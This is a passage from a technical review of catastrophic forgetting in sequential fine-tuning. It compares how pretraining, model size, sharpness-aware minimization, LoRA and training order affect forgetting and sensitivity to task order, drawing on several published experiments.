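Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, ran every comparison over five task sequences, so their results give some information about order as well as the average. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on images and DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, on text, starting from either pretrained or random weights. Each model received the task's identity along with each input. In the table, the number after ± is the spread across the five sequences.

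| Benchmark | What differs between sequences | Forgetting, random weights (points) | Forgetting, pretrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five image datasets | Order | 51.5 ± 2.6 | 38.3 ± 5.0 |
| Five text datasets | Order | 36.7 ± 6.3 | 16.7 ± 5.7 |
| Five pairs of Yahoo Answers topics | Order | 26.4 ± 5.9 | 9.5 ± 4.7 |
| Five tasks from CIFAR-100 | Classes in each task | 23.7 ± 1.1 | 7.1 ± 0.9 |
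| Twenty tasks from CIFAR-100 | Classes in each task | 39.1 ± 2.0 | 13.8 ± 2.6 |

Pretraining cut average forgetting by 13 to 25 points on every benchmark, but it did not consistently change the spread across task orders. The spread fell slightly on three benchmarks and rose on two, nearly doubling on the five image datasets. With five runs each with and without pretraining, a ratio that large would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in four, so it is weak evidence that pretraining makes order matter more. The results give no sign that pretraining makes order matter less. The spread also includes ordinary variation between reruns, because each sequence ran once with its own seed.

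### Features the tasks already share

The spread might survive partly because pretraining protects some datasets much better than others. Pretrained DistilBERT forgot almost nothing of DBPedia and AGNews, where the task is to sort Wikipedia and news articles by topic, but it forgot a lot of Yelp and Amazon, where the task is to rate customer reviews. Mehta and colleagues suggest that this is because it was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, which are closer to articles than to reviews. If so, training on reviews early causes a lot of forgetting, while the position of the articles hardly matters. Accuracy on Yelp also recovered when the model trained on Amazon later, so the order of the two review datasets relative to the others matters too.

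Chen and colleagues found that less forgetting was linked to better transfer, which gives some support to the idea that retained features help later learning. The exception was fitting the head first, which transferred best despite forgetting more of the earlier tasks than some other methods. But this method also kept more of the network's accuracy on ImageNet, the pretraining task, so it fits the pattern if forgetting includes the loss of pretrained skills.

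Pretraining didn't reduce average forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On five CIFAR-10 tasks in random orders, forgetting averaged 28.2 points when plain fine-tuning started from random weights and 29.0 when it started from ImageNet weights. The 95% interval around the average widened from ±3.0 to ±8.0. Image size and training length may explain the difference from Mehta and colleagues, who enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, and trained for 5 epochs per task. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and seem to have kept the images at 32 pixels, a size at which the pretrained network was already much less accurate on ImageNet. Pretrained features can't protect much against forgetting if they suit the new images badly or if long training overwrites them.

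### Larger pretrained models

Mehta and colleagues also fine-tuned language models of different sizes on the same five sequences. Their results are the best evidence that a different starting model can shrink the gap between task orders.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Forgetting, 5 text tasks (points) | Forgetting, 15 text tasks (points) | Final accuracy, 15 text tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
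| DistilBERT | 66 | 16.7 ± 5.7 | 18.8 ± 4.0 | 47.0 ± 3.5 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 13.6 ± 3.4 | 19.2 ± 3.0 | 52.9 ± 2.8 |
| BERT-large | 336 | 10.2 ± 2.5 | 23.4 ± 1.4 | 53.8 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 9.5 ± 2.0 | 21.0 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 3.1 |

Across the three BERT models, the spread between task orders shrank with size on both benchmarks, though each spread is a rough estimate from five runs. Average forgetting also fell with size on five tasks, but it rose with size on fifteen, partly because the larger models learned each task better and so had more accuracy to lose. BERT-large had the highest average forgetting on fifteen tasks, even though task order affected its results least. RoBERTa-base, which is about the size of BERT-base but was pretrained on more varied data, forgot less than BERT-base on five tasks and finished with higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

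According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that larger pretrained models forget less because their internal representations are more nearly orthogonal, so learning one thing disturbs others less. In the linear two-task formula, the gap between orders is proportional to sin²θ cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the tasks' inputs, and it falls to zero as θ approaches 90 degrees. If their explanation is right, larger models should also be less sensitive to order.

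More recent results on language models don't show a general benefit from size. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started out more capable, but models of every size lost a lot of earlier ability in reaching high accuracy on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped language models by size and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting after instruction tuning and preference tuning, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. Neither paper compares task orders, so the spread between orders could still shrink with size in these models.

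### Flatter loss

For a well-learned task, the rise in loss from curvature, described earlier, can be written as

½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where Δ is the movement of the weights during later training and κ is the curvature of the old task's loss in that direction. In the two-weight example under A→B, training on B moves the weights by 1.5 along b, and the curvature of A's error in that direction is 0.5. This gives ½ × 2.25 × 0.5 = 0.5625, the forgetting found earlier. Under B→A, the curvature is also 0.5 but the second movement is zero.

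Halving the curvature for both tasks would therefore halve the forgetting in each order and the gap between the orders in points, but the worse order would still be worse by the same proportion. The better order could change only if something reduced one task's curvature more than the other's.

Pretraining seems to lead to flatter solutions. Mehta and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise within a small neighbourhood of the weights after each task. On the five image datasets, this was 2.1 for networks with random starting weights and 0.1 for pretrained ones. The relative difference on text was much smaller, 32.7 against 28.3. As training continued past the first image task, the pretrained network moved about as far from its first solution as the other network did, but its loss on that task rose much less. This is evidence against smaller weight movement as the reason these pretrained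 networks forget less.

Flatness can help without any pretrained features. Mehta and colleagues tried MetaInit, which sets the initial weights so that the loss surface is nearly linear around them, without reference to any task. On a sequence of tasks made from pairs of digits, it cut forgetting from 17.6 to 9.8 points. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) did better, with 7.7 points of forgetting when training started from ordinary random weights. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short way uphill, then uses the gradient from there to update the original weights, which steers training towards flat regions.

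SAM also reduced forgetting in pretrained models, but its effect on the spread across task sequences was mixed. Forgetting fell from 38.3 ± 5.0 to 25.6 ± 4.4 points on the five image datasets and from 16.7 ± 5.7 to 13.9 ± 3.5 on the five text datasets, with a slightly smaller spread on the images and a clearly smaller one on the text. In BERT-large on fifteen tasks, forgetting fell from 23.4 ± 1.4 to 17.1 ± 4.3, but the results depended more on the sequence.

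Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead applied SAM during pretraining and compared it with AdamW in language models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets, including computer code and school mathematics. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the loss on the original pretraining data rose by 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after AdamW when both versions had reached the same loss on the code. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining also reduced forgetting, even where they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

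Watts and colleagues then continued pretraining an existing model with about a billion parameters for 50 billion tokens, using either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM version lost 31% less benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 22% less on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less on general instructions. SAM didn't help after fine-tuning on music data. They measured curvature and how far the weights moved separately, and traced the improvement to lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, not to the weights moving less.

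These are strong results about how much fine-tuning erases, but each model was fine-tuned only once, so they can't show whether task order matters. The models forgot some of their pretraining, not an earlier fine-tuning task. After one small step on each task, the order effect depends on the Hessians of the two fine-tuning losses, and a region where the pretraining loss is flat may not be flat for either of them.

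### Training fewer weights

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on four tasks in a row: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Over five seeds, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. But average accuracy at the end was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

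A model can forget less and still finish worse because it learned less. Adding the forgetting on the first three tasks back to final accuracy gives an average accuracy just after training on each task of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60%, since that answer makes up about half of RTE and SST-2, 68% of MRPC and 69% of CoLA. The LoRA models may therefore have had very little to forget.

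The pattern was similar when Pandey added two more tasks. LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but accuracy on MRPC fell by 36 to 38 points. A model that switched from always giving MRPC's more common answer to always giving the less common one would lose about 37 points.

Pandey attributes LoRA's advantage to freezing the backbone rather than to the low rank of the added matrices. Forgetting was 14.8% when only the last two of BERT's twelve layers could change and 13.2% when only the last one could. It dropped to 5.2% when about 95% of the weights were frozen, and to 3.1% when all twelve layers were frozen. In separate tests on GPT-2, the four tasks' average features were more similar with a frozen backbone (0.999, where 1 is identical) than after full fine-tuning (0.894). This fits the shared-features explanation, but freezing the backbone also limits how much features can differ,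 which may partly explain the high similarity.

Pandey's main comparison uses a single task order, so its 4.8-point spread under full fine-tuning comes from different seeds. Pandey also found less forgetting with LoRA in several other orders, but this result is again about average forgetting. The most direct evidence is still Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's finding that order effects were typically much smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

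Training the backbone more slowly, without freezing it, can also reduce order sensitivity. Starting from ImageNet weights, Chen and colleagues found that fitting the head first cut forgetting from 29.0 ± 8.0 points to 3.4 ± 1.1 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, and from 24.3 ± 4.2 to 4.5 ± 0.5 on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks. Both average forgetting and its variation between orders shrank. But the head-first runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which could explain much of the improvement.

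### Two pretrained architectures on five image datasets

In *PatchAdaNet*, Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest order effects on images. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the five datasets that Mehta and colleagues used (MNIST, SVHN, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), in four orders. The model had to choose among all the classes seen so far without knowing which dataset an image came from, which is harder than Mehta and colleagues' setting.

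Average accuracy over the sequence ranged from 26.7% to 66.6% across the four orders for the convolutional network, and from 52.1% to 67.6% for the transformer. In the order that ran through MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network finished at 8.3% and the transformer at 46.2%.

Aouaidjia and colleagues compared a transformer with a convolutional network, but both were partly pretrained, so the experiment compares architectures rather than pretrained and unpretrained starting points. For each model, they cut images into 16 patches, trained a small network to reconstruct each patch on a separate dataset, TinyImageNet, and then froze those small networks. The layers on top stayed trainable, with penalties on changes to important weights and on drifting features. The settings also differed, with a weight penalty 500 times as strong in the convolutional network.

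Freezing the patch networks helped the convolutional version more than the transformer. On five tasks from CIFAR-10, making these networks trainable lowered the convolutional version's accuracy by 13.0 points and the transformer's by 3.4. Yet the convolutional version was still far more sensitive to the order of the five datasets, so frozen pretrained features early in a network don't guarantee stable results across orders.

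Some of the 40-point range could be chance, but a range that large across only four orders is probably not chance alone. With the class order fixed, the convolutional network's accuracy on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks varied from 17.9% to 28.5% across 15 seeds, and the transformer's from 29.3% to 32.9%. Aouaidjia and colleagues attribute the 40-point range to abrupt changes from an easy dataset to a very different one, but four of the 120 possible orders are too few to separate that from the effect of which dataset comes first.

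### What the network learned first

Early training could matter even after the network has forgotten what it learned then. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this in networks trained from scratch in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. One run trains first on the target data, and the other trains first on different data. Both then train on the same mixture, with three updates on the target data for every one on the other data. The measure is the final loss on the target data in the other-first run minus that in the target-first run. A positive value means that the early training on other data did lasting harm.

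This differs from comparing A→B with B→A, because the runs share a second phase and see different amounts of each kind of data.

The first experiments used small fully connected networks of various widths on three image datasets. Some networks trained first on real images with random labels, which a network can memorise but which teach it little of use. Narrow networks that started this way did much worse on the target task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and was close to zero in the widest. By the end, the narrow networks had forgotten most of the random labels but still did worse on the target.

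Harwani and Zheng suggest that wide networks can use different units for the new task, while narrow ones have to repurpose the old units. They compared the units most active on the random labels after the first phase with those most active on the target at the end. The two sets generally overlapped less in wider networks, though the measure became less reliable when it counted only the most active units. This evidence is correlational, and they don't claim to know why the old units are hard to reuse.

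Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or one of code, mathematics, German and Finnish, and the second half was mostly English. At all three sizes, models that started on other data had a higher final loss on English than models that started on English. The evidence for the benefit of size claimed in the paper's title therefore comes mainly from the image networks. Harwani and Zheng attribute the persistent gap to giving the larger models more data, which kept all the models short of capacity.

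That explanation is doubtful. By the end of training, the billion-parameter model had processed about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, and the smallest about 2.9, far less than the roughly 800 tokens per parameter that Watts and colleagues used when comparing model sizes. A simpler explanation is that the English-first models spent 87.5% of their updates on English, and the others 37.5%. The models that started on other data generally did better on a combined test of both kinds of text, which would be expected if the amount of each kind matters.

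The result matters for fine-tuning mainly as a warning about the richer-source explanation. Early training on a different dataset may supply useful features, but in a small network it can also use up capacity that the later task needs. Harwani and Zheng reduced the harm by using batches from a fixed sample of the target data for 30% of updates throughout training. When they removed the old data from the second phase, as in ordinary sequential fine-tuning, this method still helped a 100-million-parameter model learn German and Finnish after English, but made little difference for code and mathematics.
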